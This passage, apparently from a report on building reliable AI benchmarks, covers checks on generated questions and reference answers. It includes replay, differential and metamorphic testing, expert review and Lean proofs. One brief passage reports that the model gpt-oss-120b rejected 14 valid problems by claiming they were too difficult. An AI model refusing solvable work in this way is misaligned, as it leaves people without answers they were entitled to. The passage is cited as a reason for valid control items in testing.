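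A builder who wants to test that ability can make "no solution" the reference answer, but this needs stronger evidence than discarding does, because labelling a valid instance impossible causes false rejections, while discarding it only loses a question. A solver's failure to converge is not enough evidence. For three of their five families, Yang and Wang used a third-party structural simulator to confirm each planted flaw directly, for instance by showing that the beam collapses before it reaches the stated load.

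The benchmark also needs valid problems as a control, because a program that always printed "cannot solve" would score 100% on flawed problems alone. In Yang and Wang's test, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 flawed problems and 14 valid ones, each time citing the difficulty of the calculation. Yang and Wang therefore also count joint successes, in which a model solves the valid problem and rejects its flawed twin.

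Replies that point out a flaw and then solve a corrected problem are harder to grade. Fable 5.1's reply about the beam would be useful to many engineers, but a strict comparator gives it no credit for noticing the bad reading. An impossible problem can also have several reasonable corrections. For the winch, a solver could raise the current, reduce the load or allow more time, and each would give a different resistance. A comparator that accepted them all could no longer detect wrong answers. A comparator could instead record the status and the numbers separately, so that "flawed, but here is the answer without the gauge reading" would count as a rejection.

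A small change in wording can sometimes make an impossible question answerable. "How should they cross the river?" presupposes that they can, but "Can they cross, and if so, how?" has a correct answer for both five pairs and six, provided the comparator accepts "no" when the existence test finds no solution.

### What strict constraints leave out

Constraint tests can also reject valid questions by ruling out values that are physically possible. Sharan and colleagues treat a friction coefficient above 1 as impossible, but racing tyres can exceed 1 on a dry track. Their limit of 10¹⁵ m, about a tenth of a light-year, is reasonable for textbook mechanics, but in an astronomy benchmark it would flag the distance to every star except the Sun.

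Strict rules can also favour easy questions. Of 1,415 candidate problems, Sharan and colleagues removed 80 that needed fewer than two formulas. They suggest that the language model may have been writing "safe" but simple problems because those pass the checks, although some topics, such as centres of mass, naturally lead to short calculations. With these checks, each accepted problem took between 22 and 122 calls to the model.

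BeyondBench excludes puzzles whose solutions would exceed a model's output limit, and shrinks a puzzle by 20% at a time until its solution fits. For models limited to 32,000 tokens, it stops the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks, at eight disks. This fairly avoids penalising a model for running out of space. But Apple's reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks, so a test with this limit would show little of what happens beyond that point.

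Constraints can make a benchmark harder. Yang and Wang's rule about shortcuts removes problems that a solver could get right by a crude method, so the remaining set is harder than a typical textbook chapter. Their scores therefore describe performance on that selected set, not on engineering mechanics in general.

The hardest valid questions may also be the ones closest to impossible. In the River Crossing rerun, Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled most with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, and the puzzle has no solution with six. A builder who rejected every question close to impossible would remove those cases but keep the 100-pair case, where the pairs can cross in a larger boat by repeating one simple pattern.

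## Runtime and solution-integrity checks, and what they miss

Constraint tests reject bad questions, and builders use other automatic checks to find bad scripts. These checks test whether the script finishes, returns everything the question asks for, gives the same result twice, reproduces the source problem's known answer (replay), and prints steps that are consistent with the numbers in them. They are easy enough to run on every template, but only replay compares the script's output with an answer from another source, and usually only one such answer is available.

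### Running the script

Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Functional Abstractions*, had a language model turn competition mathematics problems into templates. They discarded a candidate unless it passed five tests:

1. The code contains all the required functions.
2. It runs without errors.
3. Repeated draws give different values.
4. The same values always give the same answer.
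5. The original values give the original question and answer.

A runtime check, such as test 2, can miss a crash that only rare values cause. Suppose a script divides by a − b, and the generator draws a and b as whole numbers from 1 to 100. One draw in 100 makes them equal and crashes the script. Twenty random runs would probably miss this, but a builder who deliberately tested a = b would find it.

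Gull and colleagues run each EngTrace template with 500 random seeds, which gives 500 sets of values. One template calculates the peak flow of rainwater from a piece of land:

Q = C × i × A / 360

Here C is the runoff coefficient, roughly the share of the rain that runs off, i is the rainfall in millimetres per hour, A is the area in hectares, and Q is the flow in cubic metres per second. The code stops with an error if Q falls outside the range 0.1 to 6.0, so the runtime check also enforces that constraint. If the author had typed 3600 instead of 360, many small areas would give a flow below 0.1, which would stop some of the 500 runs. Typing 365 would make every flow 1.4% too low, but every run would still finish.

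### Complete answers and units

Imani and colleagues specify in their prompt which values each SymPyBench script must return, so a program can easily check that none is missing. Units are harder to check, since the three scripts they print in full return numbers without units. If a source solution gave the winch motor's power as 3.03 kW, a check would mark the correct script's 3,033.6 as wrong unless it converted watts to kilowatts.

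A comparator that tries many conversions can be too lenient. EngTrace's comparator accepts an answer that differs from the reference by a factor such as 1,000, whatever unit the model writes, because models often answer in kilonewtons instead of newtons. A spring stiffness of 4 N/m would therefore match a reference answer of 4,000 N/m. Such false acceptances seem to have little effect on EngTrace's scores. When Gull and colleagues tried a stricter comparator that took the written units into account, along with several other changes, no model's score moved by more than 0.8 percentage points.

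A quantity can have correct units and still make no physical sense. One published SymPyBench example asks for the electric field around a nucleus that "contains 1.3 protons". The script converts the number of protons to a dimensionless quantity, so 1.3 passes the unit check. The generator probably started from a question about a hydrogen atom, which has one proton, and raised that number by 30%. A constraint test requiring a whole number would have rejected this instance.

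### The same result twice

To test repeatability, Gull and colleagues generate every instance again in a separate process and require identical text. The separate process makes the test stricter because Python can order the same set of words differently each time it starts. A script that takes the first word may therefore be consistent within one run but not between runs. They also publish a cryptographic hash, or digital fingerprint, of each released instance so that anyone who regenerates the questions can detect a change.

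### Replay on the original values

Replay removed more SymPyBench material than any other filter. Imani and colleagues discarded about 12% of the code at this stage, compared with about 5% of problems for relying on a figure or another question and 4.5% for badly structured records. The 12% includes scripts with wrong inputs, results or units, but they give no breakdown, so it is unclear how many scripts had a wrong formula. The percentage also doesn't show how many wrong scripts passed.

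A wrong script can easily pass if the original numbers are unlucky. Suppose a template asks for the area of a square with side s, and the script returns 2s:

| Side s | Correct area | Script returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (original) | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 10 | 100 | 20 |

Two is a poor test value because 2 + 2, 2 × 2 and 2² are all equal. One is also poor because multiplying by 1 or squaring it changes nothing. The source problem usually supplies only one known answer, and more would help a great deal. Two different polynomials of degree 2 or less can agree at no more than two values. For example, s² and 2s agree only at 0 and 2. If the script is known to compute such a polynomial, three correct answers at different values of s prove that it is right.

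Some published scripts have this weakness. Khan and colleagues print five scripts that passed all their tests, and at least three of them give wrong answers for new values. Two are easy to check by hand:

| Question | Original values | New values | Correct answer | Script returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide one number in scientific notation by another | 9 × 10⁸ and 3 × 10³ | 5 × 10³ and 2 × 10⁴ | 0.25 | 0 |
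| Probability that x < y at a random point in a rectangle | 3 wide, 2 high | 4 wide, 5 high | 0.6 | 0.1 |

The division script drops everything after the decimal point. This doesn't affect the original answer, 300,000, because it is a whole number. But the generator draws both numbers from the same ranges, so in half of all draws the first number is smaller than the second and the script returns 0.

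The rectangle script calculates a probability by dividing a triangle's area by the rectangle's area. It always uses 2 as the triangle's area, which is right only for certain rectangles, including the original. The original is wider than it is high, but the generator redraws the width until it is no greater than the height. Replay therefore tests the script on a case that the template can't generate. For a rectangle 1 wide and 1.5 high, the script returns a probability of 1.33.

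The third faulty script is supposed to find the remainder when x² is divided by m, given two conditions on x. It ignores the conditions and always sets x to 52, which gives the right remainder for the original question.

Khan and colleagues correctly point out that a program that fails their tests cannot be valid, but one that passes can still be invalid. Their method also generates many candidates for each problem, for example 50, which gives wrong scripts more chances to pass by luck. They then trained a model on candidates that passed, and over four further rounds of training the pass rate on the hardest problems rose from 66% to 79%. That rate includes scripts containing a number copied from the original solution, so the share of correct scripts may have risen by less.

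To estimate how many wrong answers can remain, Zhou and colleagues examined the output of their own implementation of VarBench. It produced new instances for almost all the GSM8K problems they tried, and 95% of the reference answers met their standard of correctness. For MATH, a collection of competition problems, it produced instances for only 59% of the originals, and 87% of those had correct answers.

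Replay is even weaker if the script itself produced the recorded answer, because running it again repeats any mistake. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* found this with the errors in RuleArena's tax references and OpenExempt's valuations.

### Agreement between a formula and the code

For SymPyBench's multiple-choice questions, comparing the formula with the script at about 20 random sets of inputs is a good way to catch algebra mistakes in the formula, because two different formulas rarely agree at that many points. A match is weak evidence that the script is right, because Imani and colleagues asked a language model for a formula that matched the script's output.

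The value of agreement depends on how often the formula repeats the script's mistake. Let q be the share of scripts that are wrong, and c the chance that the formula has the same error as a wrong script. Assume that the formula is always right when the script is right. Then the share of wrong scripts among those that pass is:

qc / (qc + 1 − q)

If 5% of scripts are wrong and the formula repeats the error 80% of the time, 4.0% of the passing scripts are wrong. If it repeats the error 10% of the time, the share falls to 0.5%. If it always repeats the error, the share stays at 5% because the check removes no wrong scripts. These rates are illustrative, but a second answer that the same model writes to match the first is likely to repeat a high share of its errors.

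The formula check also covers only part of the benchmark. SymPyBench has multiple-choice versions only of problems with a single question, so the three-part winch problem would not get this check.

### Steps that follow from their own numbers

EngTrace's templates print a worked solution, which allows a further test. For each of the 500 seeds, Gull and colleagues verify that:

- the template generates an instance without an error
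- a separate process generates exactly the same instance
- the solution has numbered steps and one marked answer
- no printed expression is malformed
- every printed calculation gives its printed result, to the precision shown

They call the last test the closure check. Its program could not parse six line patterns in four templates, so they checked those by hand. All 150 templates passed.

None of these tests compares the formula with a textbook. In the rainwater template, the correct flow for C = 0.90, i = 80 and A = 15 is 3.00 m³/s. With the mistyped constant, the solution would print "0.90 * 80 * 15.0 / 365 = 2.96", which is correct arithmetic and passes the closure check.

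Gull and colleagues planted four kinds of similar errors to test their expert reviewers. In three of them, a wrong constant, unit conversion or sign ran through the code, the printed steps and the answer, so the closure check could not have found it. The check could have found only the fourth kind, a wrong result on a single printed line. The experts also rejected, by majority vote, 15 real templates that had passed a separate screening by language models.

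The closure check needs only the printed solution, so anyone can apply it to a published example. Three of the four resistances in SymPyBench's winch illustration fail it, including the 0.31 Ω printed for 17.4 A. The two powers printed for that instance differ by 92.0 W, which implies a resistance of 0.304 Ω. Rounding the powers to the nearest 0.1 W cannot explain the mismatch, because it leaves the resistance between 0.303 and 0.305 Ω.

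Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured the limits of consistency checks, though on scientific results rather than benchmark scripts. A program that checked whether the numbers in a report matched their sources flagged all 49 reports that were inconsistent with their results file or run log, but none of the 25 in which the report, results file and log all contained the same wrong result. A language model flagged 23 of those 25, though it also made mistakes.

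### Grading the reference solution

The checks so far examine the script. A dry run tests the comparator by submitting the reference solution as if a model had written it. *CODE2BENCH* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this for a programming benchmark whose tasks come from functions in public software projects, not templates. The reference answers come from running each function on about 500 generated inputs. Before testing any model, the researchers submit the original function and require it to pass every test. If it fails, something is wrong with the code that loads the tests, runs them or compares the results.

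A dry run would have exposed a fault in LegalBench, whose tax questions come from hand-written cases. Its comparator accepts a whole number p for a reference answer r if:

|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1

When r is 0, this becomes |10p − 1| < 0.1, which requires p to be between 0.09 and 0.11. No whole number falls in that range, so the comparator rejects even the correct answer, 0. According to *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, this affects 4 of the 96 test cases.

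The same comparator has a second fault that a dry run could miss. It deletes decimal points before reading a number, so it reads $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. The reference answer for that case, $259,487, has no decimal point and would pass. A builder would have to submit the correct answer in several forms to find this fault.

A dry run with correct answers also can't reveal false acceptances, because a comparator that accepted every answer would pass. All 2,250 of EngTrace's own solutions score as correct under its comparator, yet six of its templates also ask for a label, such as which chemical runs out first in a reaction, that the comparator never checks. Builders therefore need to submit wrong answers too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* reports such a test on an office task in which an AI agent must tell managers what some equipment costs and whether the budget covers it. Replies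 with the right cost but the wrong conclusion about the budget got full credit.

A dry run cannot detect a wrong reference answer, because it compares that answer with itself. The script that returns 2s for the area of a square would get full marks.

### How many random tests are enough

Suppose a bug affects a share p of a template's instances. One randomly chosen instance avoids the bug with probability 1 − p. If a builder draws n instances independently, the chance that all of them avoid it is:

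(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of instances affected | Random tests | Chance of missing the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | 36% |
| 1% | 20 | 82% |
| 1% | 500 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 500 | 61% |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 5% |

As a rule of thumb, if a bug affects a fraction p of instances, it takes about 3/p tests to have a 95% chance of finding it. So 500 tests without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, only bugs that affect more than about 0.6% of instances.

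Rarer bugs may matter little in a small released set. EngTrace releases 15 instances of each template, so a bug affecting 0.1% of a template's instances has only a 1.5% chance of appearing among them. A builder with a fixed set can also run the automatic checks on every released instance instead of only a sample.

Random tests may miss some lines of a script, so Zhang and colleagues keep a task only if its tests run every branch of the reference function, meaning both outcomes of each decision in the code. This would expose a crash in a rarely used branch, but it can't reveal that a branch is missing. For example, RuleArena's tax script has no code for setting a negative tax-form line to zero, so tests could run every branch without revealing the omission.

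The formula (1 − p)ⁿ also assumes that a test recognises a wrong answer when it meets one. If it does so only with probability d, the chance of missing the bug becomes:

(1 − pd)ⁿ

If a bug affects 5% of instances, the chance of missing it in 20 test runs is 36% when the checks detect every wrong answer, and 90% when they detect only 10% of them. If they detect none, more runs make no difference. A missing zero made 27 of RuleArena's 300 tax answers wrong. If each run had included a test that could detect a wrong answer, the chance of missing the bug would have been less than one in a trillion. In EngTrace's rainwater template, typing 365 instead of 360 would affect every instance, but all 500 automated runs would still pass.

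## Checking the script against an independent answer

EngTrace's automated runs miss the mistyped rainwater constant because none of them compares the flow with a value that someone obtained another way. That value could come from a second program, a person working by hand, or a computer-checked proof. Each of these checks relies on the same argument:

1. The script and another source give the same answer to the same question.
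2. Their errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.
3. Two unrelated mistakes rarely lead to the same number.
4. The shared answer is therefore probably right.

Suppose each source is wrong on 5% of questions, and two unrelated mistakes give the same number one time in ten:

| Errors with a common cause | Both right | Both wrong, same answer | Wrong share of agreed answers |
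|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.25% | 0.025% | 0.03% |
| Half | about 92.5% | about 2.5% | 2.6% |
| All | 95% | 5% | 5% |

Checking the script's output against a separately produced answer removes almost every wrong answer if their errors are independent. If half the errors have a common cause, such as a misprint in a textbook used for both, the check removes only about half of them.

The other premises can fail too. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, which raises the wrong share from 0.03% to 0.28% even when the errors are independent. The two sources may also be based on a different question from the one given to the model. For example, a second program written from SymPyBench's structured record of a problem would repeat any number copied incorrectly into that record.

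### Programs by different people, and by the same model

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs seldom fail together. Engineers had relied on this assumption when they proposed running several such programs in safety-critical systems and taking a vote on their outputs. For the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program for a simplified missile-defence problem, all from the same specification. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs.

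The programs were good, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 130 such inputs. The students had not copied from each other, but some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different people went wrong on the same ones. The experiment counted failures on the same input even when the wrong answers differed, so it may overstate how often comparing outputs would miss an error.

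Language models have more in common than students do, because different models learn from much of the same text. Yin (2026) argues in *Grading the Graders* that an answer from another language model is "external but not independent". The argument is conceptual and includes no estimate of how large the effect is.

A better guide is an experiment by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, who generate programming problems as training data rather than as a benchmark. Several model-written programs run on each test input, and the most common output becomes the reference answer. To measure the error rate, the researchers applied this vote to 500 existing problems with known outputs:

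| Programs that vote | Correct reference answers |
|---|---|
| 4 from DeepSeek's R1 | 89.91% |
| 2 from R1, 2 from Alibaba's Qwen3 | 92.55% |
| 4 from R1, 4 from Qwen3 | 92.94% |

Replacing half the R1 programs with Qwen3 programs removed about a quarter of the errors. Doubling the size of the mixed group then helped only a little.

In a separate test with R1 alone, going from 4 programs to 16 raised the share of correct answers from 94.39% to 95.13%. If the programs had erred independently and equally often on every input, a vote among 16 would have left less than 0.1% of the answers wrong, even if every faulty program gave the same wrong output. Almost 5% were wrong, so most of the remaining errors must come from inputs on which many of the programs fail.

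A manual check of 150 of the generated problems found that the voted answers were wrong for 12.7% of them. In 94% of those cases, the problem asked for a function without specifying how to read input or print output, and its tests recorded an empty output as correct. Presumably the programs defined the function but printed nothing, so their outputs matched. Wu and colleagues added a rule to reject such problems.

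### Second implementations

Running two programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs is called differential testing. The second program is more useful if it uses a different method. For example, when the question was how soon a ball first reaches 15 m, Newton's method returned 3 seconds instead of 1. A second script that moved the ball forward in small time steps would stop at 1 second, and the mismatch would expose the error. But if both scripts used 10 m/s² for gravity and the value in the question was 9.8, their answers would match and be slightly wrong.

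*SciWalker* (2026) generates 8,178 scientific coding problems, again for training, and uses differential testing to check the solutions. For each problem, a language model writes one solution from basic numerical functions and another that calls ready-made routines from scientific libraries. The pipeline runs both and compares their results, including on boundary cases. This is a good way to find a mistake in a hand-coded algorithm, because the library routine is unlikely to contain the same one.

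Agreement between the two programs is a weaker test of whether either one solves the stated problem. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the problem, both solutions and the tests, and also reviews the result. If it chooses the wrong physical law, both programs can apply that law correctly and agree on a wrong answer. When a test fails, the same model receives the error message and may change the problem statement, the tests or the code. A repair could therefore end the disagreement by altering the program that was right.

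### Relations between answers

A builder can also test a script without a correct answer to compare it with. In metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen introduced in 1998, the tester runs one program on two or more related inputs and checks a relation that must hold between the outputs. For example, a program that computes sines must return the same value for x and π − x. Sage's test that the determinant of A² is the square of the determinant of A works the same way.

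EngTrace's spring template asks for the natural frequency of a mass on two springs, which is the square root of the combined stiffness divided by the mass. Two relations follow from the physics:

- Making the mass four times as large must halve the frequency.
- Moving the same springs from parallel to series must lower the frequency, because the series arrangement is less stiff.

The table applies them to a correct script and three faulty ones, with spring stiffnesses of 12,000 and 6,000 N/m:

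| Script | Parallel, 20 kg | Parallel, 80 kg | Series, 20 kg | Relation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 30.0 | 15.0 | 14.1 | none |
| Square root missing | 900 | 225 | 200 | mass |
| Parallel and series swapped | 14.1 | 7.1 | 30.0 | arrangement |
| Result in hertz, not rad/s | 4.77 | 2.39 | 2.25 | none |

The mass relation exposes the missing square root, because the output falls to a quarter instead of a half. Only the arrangement relation exposes the swapped formulas, which would pass EngTrace's closure check. Neither relation detects the wrong unit, because dividing every answer by 2π leaves all the ratios unchanged, but checking the script against one known answer would reveal that error.

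Metamorphic testing and replay therefore work well together. In the last section, a script that returned 2s for the area of a square passed replay because the original side was 2. Doubling the side should quadruple the area, from 4 to 16, but the script returns 8.

A relation also exposes the rounding error in the arm-wrestling template. If John beats 55% of 100 opponents in one contest and 45% of 100 in another, his losses must add up to 100. The script returns 44 and 55, which add up to 99, so at least one answer is wrong, though the relation doesn't show which.

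Someone who understands the problem has to write the relations. An author who confused springs with resistors would write the second relation backwards, and the faulty script would pass the check.

### Experts who solve the problem by hand

Gull and colleagues put EngTrace's 150 templates through two reviews, first by language models and then by engineers. Three models from families that were not being tested read each template's code and three of its instances, and scored them for physical plausibility, correct mathematics and clarity. At first, 126 templates passed. The researchers checked 45 of the models' specific criticisms, found that 34 were justified, and revised the other 24 templates. After the revisions, 147 templates passed.

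The engineers were stricter reviewers. In each of the five branches of engineering, three experts reviewed 30 templates mixed with four planted defects. They knew that defects had been planted but not in which items. For every item, each expert first solved one instance by hand, then saw the reference solution and could read the code. The three did not discuss an item until all had submitted a verdict.

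In the first round, a majority of the experts rejected 15 (about 10%) of the 147 templates that the models had passed. All the first-round rejections of real templates were in chemical, electrical and mechanical engineering, while the civil and industrial experts approved all of theirs.

The hand solutions gave 504 numbers that could be compared with a reference answer, and 459 matched within 1%. Of the 45 mismatches, 44 ended in a rejection. The experts made 103 rejections in that round, counting the planted defects, so 59 did not follow from a numerical mismatch. A reviewer who compared only final answers would have missed many of the problems behind those 59. Some planted errors changed only one printed line and left the final answer right, and an expert could also object to the wording or the scenario. One later rejection, for example, was for compressing organic compounds above the temperatures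 at which they decompose.

A hand solution is also less independent when the question supplies the formula, as the rainwater template does. An expert who followed a misprinted formula without checking it would reproduce its error.

Every expert rejected all four planted defects in their branch, for a total of 60 out of 60. This is strong evidence that they were reading carefully, but there were only 20 different defects. A panel that missed 14% of such errors would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 20. The defects also didn't test whether the experts would notice a question that left out necessary information.

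Revision and review continued for six rounds, until all three experts had approved every template. The experts saw only a few instances of each template, but they could also read the code that generates the rest.

### Proving the reference answer

RePro, a system by Zhou and colleagues, checks an answer by proving it rather than by comparing it with an independent answer. It rewrites an existing question and keeps the new one only if it can prove the answer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The process has four stages and doesn't use an oracle script.

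The language model Qwen3-Max rewrites a question by changing its numbers, conditions and story, and is instructed not to solve it. The model then screens the rewritten questions and discards any that are ambiguous, contradictory or unrealistic. For example, a question about the cost per page of two notebooks became one about a student who pays $16 for four sketchbooks of 80 sheets each and wants the cost per sheet in cents.

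A smaller model translates the question into a formal statement, in this case (16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5. Lean checks that the statement is well formed. Qwen3-Max then compares it with the English question three times, and the system rejects the statement unless all three verdicts are "consistent".

Another model gets up to three attempts to write a proof. Lean checks each attempt and rejects any proof of a false statement. If the translation had given 6 cents, no valid proof would exist.

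In answer matching, a language model copies the answer from the text of the proof. It must not calculate or simplify anything, even 2 + 3 to 5. A further check confirms that the copied value is what the question asks for, not an intermediate result.

A proof can establish more than substituting an answer back into an equation can. One rewritten question asks for all values of x at which the function 5x − 12 equals its inverse. The proof shows that the solution set is exactly {3}, so no root is wrong or missing. Another question asks for the smallest value that satisfies a condition, and its proof shows that the value works and that nothing smaller does.

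The VarBench scripts from the last section gave correct references for 95.14% of GSM8K rewrites and 87.36% of MATH rewrites, so about one MATH reference in eight was wrong, enough to distort a model's score. Zhou and colleagues report 100% for RePro on both, which is partly true by definition because RePro discards every question without a verified answer. Easier questions don't fully explain the difference, since VarBench's references were only 89.23% correct on the MATH problems that RePro could handle.

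A human audit gives more direct evidence. Reviewers judged 2,400 rewritten questions, 600 from each of four methods, without seeing the proofs or the system's verdicts. They agreed with the system every time, which is unusual for human reviewers. They found no errors in RePro's 600 questions. If they missed none, RePro's true error rate is probably below about 0.5%.

Proofs have a cost in lost questions:

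| Source of the original problems | Share that yielded a verified question |
|---|---|
| GSM8K | 88.3% |
| MATH, level 1 (easiest) | 92.2% |
| MATH, level 2 | 75.8% |
| MATH, level 3 | 73.9% |
| MATH, level 4 | 57.1% |
| MATH, level 5 (hardest) | 33.7% |
| AIME 2025, a harder competition | 0 of 30 |

Overall, 59.16% of the MATH problems yielded a question, almost the same as VarBench's yield. Using proofs therefore improved accuracy on MATH without losing more questions than VarBench did, but it lost more on GSM8K.

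The losses mainly reflect the limits of the tools, not which questions have provable answers. RePro used a prover with 8 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. When Zhou and colleagues tried a different small prover, more than 94% of its failures involved stray text that made the Lean code invalid. Stronger provers should recover many of the lost questions. For now, a benchmark that kept only what RePro could prove would contain too few hard problems. The researchers compensated by drawing more problems at the harder levels until they had about 200 questions at each.

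A more basic limit is that a Lean proof doesn't check the translation from English into Lean. Suppose a question asks how many 40-seat buses 100 pupils need, and the correct answer is 3. If the translation divides 100 by 40 as natural numbers, Lean drops the remainder and will accept a proof that the result is 2. The proof is valid, but the statement it proves doesn't match the question. The arm-wrestling script had a similar error, where `int` turned half a person into zero.

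RePro's screening prompt includes a specific warning about rounding, and the audit suggests that the screen works well on problems of this kind. But the same model that wrote the question also gives all three verdicts, with its output randomness set to zero, so they are nearly one verdict repeated. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the screen does not prove that the English and the Lean match.

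Each RePro proof also covers only one question, whereas a correct script covers every instance of a template. A builder could try to prove a general statement about the template, replacing the numbers with variables and stating their permitted ranges as conditions. This would replace thousands of easy proofs with one harder proof.

### Keeping only the questions that a solver gets right

An easier check is to give each question to a strong language model and keep it only if the model's answer matches the script's. Because the model works from the English text, this can catch wording that doesn't match the code. However, the answers may differ because the script is wrong, the question is unclear, or the model failed, and discarding every mismatch doesn't distinguish between these cases.

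In this invented example, a benchmark starts with 800 easy questions and 200 hard ones, and 10% of the reference answers in each group are wrong. A solver gets 95% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones right, and agrees with a wrong reference 2% of the time. The table also includes two models under test, whose mistakes are unrelated to the solver's. The models' scores count only questions with correct references.

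| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,000 | 740 |
| Wrong references | 100 | 2 |
| Hard questions | 200 | 54 |
| Model A (solves 90% of easy, 60% of hard) | 84% | 88% |
| Model B (solves 95% of easy, 30% of hard) | 82% | 90% |

The filter removes almost all the wrong references, but it also removes most of the hard questions and reverses the ranking of the two models. Model A loses its lead because it is strong on the kind of question the solver could not answer. The solver would score nearly 100% if it gave the same answers again.

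Liu and Ran (2026), in *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning*, used this kind of filter for a benchmark of 2,000 word problems. A program first creates an arithmetic expression and computes its value, then a language model turns the expression into a story, and a solver has to recover the value from the story. For problems with six-digit numbers, the share of new candidates that passed fell as the number of operations rose:

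| Operations | Candidates | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60 | 46 (77%) |
| 5 | 75 | 48 (64%) |
| 6 | 196 | 95 (48%) |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote and solved all of these questions. Longer expressions are harder to describe clearly and harder to solve, and the pass rates don't show how much each difficulty contributes.

When a six-operation question failed, Liu and Ran often had the model write a new story for the same expression, instead of drawing a new expression that might be easier. This is a good partial remedy because it fixes unclear wording without changing the arithmetic, but it doesn't help with an expression that the solver always gets wrong. They also kept an expression's structure only if its versions with three-, four-, five- and six-digit numbers all passed, so a solver error on any one of the four could exclude it.

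X-Coder's filter was less strict. It dropped a problem only if OpenAI's GPT-5 failed all its tests, but that still removed about 36.9% of the problems. Wu and colleagues reason that a problem is probably flawed if such a capable model fails it completely. They don't measure how many of the dropped problems were sound but difficult. Losing some of these may be acceptable in training data, but a benchmark needs them to distinguish the strongest models.

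Another option is to review mismatched questions instead of discarding them. Taherkhani, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* for 480 questions about what happens inside real Python software when it runs. They wrote the questions with AI assistance instead of templates, and got the reference answers by running the software and recording its behaviour. An AI agent then tried each question. When its answer differed from the recorded one, the researchers read through the agent's work. They rewrote the question if it was ambiguous and kept it unchanged if the agent had made a mistake.

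The agent could also run code, while the models under test could only read it, so a question that was easy for the agent to confirm could still be hard for the models. The best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 37.71%. People had to spend time reading the agent's work, but this kept questions that automatic filtering would have removed. If Taherkhani and colleagues had kept only the questions that GPT-5.4 answered correctly under test conditions, 181 of the 480 would have remained, including just 4 of the 92 about how values pass from one line of code to another.

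## The arithmetic of wrong reference answers

Few benchmark builders can prove every answer correct or have experts solve every question by hand, so some wrong references usually remain. Their effect on a model's score depends on how many there are, which questions they belong to, and how often the model's answers match them.

### From real accuracy to observed accuracy

Let e be the share of questions with a wrong reference answer, and let a be a model's accuracy on the other, sound questions. Let m be the chance that the model's answer matches a wrong reference. The model gets credit for a share a of the sound questions, which make up 1 − e of the benchmark, and for a share m of the faulty ones:

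observed accuracy = (1 − e)a + em

Zhou and colleagues measured an error rate of 12.64% for VarBench's references on competition mathematics. If a model never matches a wrong reference, m is 0 and only the first term remains:

| Accuracy on sound questions | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 87.4% |
| 95% | 83.0% |
| 90% | 78.6% |

Even a perfect model can score at most 87.4%. The gap between the other two models shrinks from 5 points to 4.4.

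A high score also limits how many references can be wrong. Gull and colleagues report that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 98.8% on EngTrace. Unless the model makes the same mistakes as the scripts, wrong references can have lowered its score by at most 1.2 points, the equivalent of fewer than two of the 150 templates.

Dividing a model's score by 1 − e gives its accuracy on sound questions only if m is 0, meaning that the model matched none of the wrong references. In that case, a score of 78.6% corresponds to an accuracy of 90%. If the model had matched half of the wrong references, the same score would correspond to an accuracy of 82.8%.

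### How often models match a wrong reference

When the answer is a number, a wrong answer is usually unlikely to match a wrong reference, because there are many ways to be wrong. A missing zero in RuleArena's tax script made 27 references wrong. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, three models answered all 27 questions, and only one of the 81 answers matched the wrong reference. That model happened to reach the same total through different errors from the script's.

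Matches are more common in multiple-choice questions. If a question has four options and the reference is wrong, a model that guesses at random picks the reference a quarter of the time, while a model that knows the right answer never does. If a model always either knows the answer or guesses at random, m is (1 − a)/3. With the 12.64% error rate, models at 95% and 90% would then score 83.2% and 79.0%. The gap shrinks to 4.2 points because the weaker model gains slightly more credit from matching wrong references.

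A model can also learn a benchmark's mistakes. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) finds that about 10.5% of the labels in a human-labelled collection of document images are wrong. A model that matched none of the wrong labels (m = 0) could score at most 89.5%, yet one model scores 98.8%. Even if it classified every correctly labelled image correctly, it must have matched at least 88% of the wrong labels. The training images come from the same collection, and about 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set. Here the wrong labels barely lower the score, but the score is a poor measure of how well the model classifies documents.

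### When rankings survive

For two models, A and B, subtracting one observed accuracy from the other gives:

observed gap = (1 − e)(a_A − a_B) + e(m_A − m_B)

If both models are scored against the same references and have the same m, the second term is zero. The gap between their scores shrinks, but the model that does better on sound questions still scores higher, apart from sampling noise.

B can overtake A if it matches wrong references more often. When 12.64% of references are wrong, A loses a one-point lead once B's m is about 7 points higher than A's. Erasing a five-point lead would require a difference of about 35 points.

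Differences in m are plausible when a language model wrote the scripts, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the scores of less accurate models, especially those related to that model, and lowered the scores of more accurate ones.

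*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even stronger agreement. On multiple-choice questions that models missed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These rates probably overstate the problem for numerical answers, which have no short list of wrong options. But two programs that both omit a square root will still return the same number.

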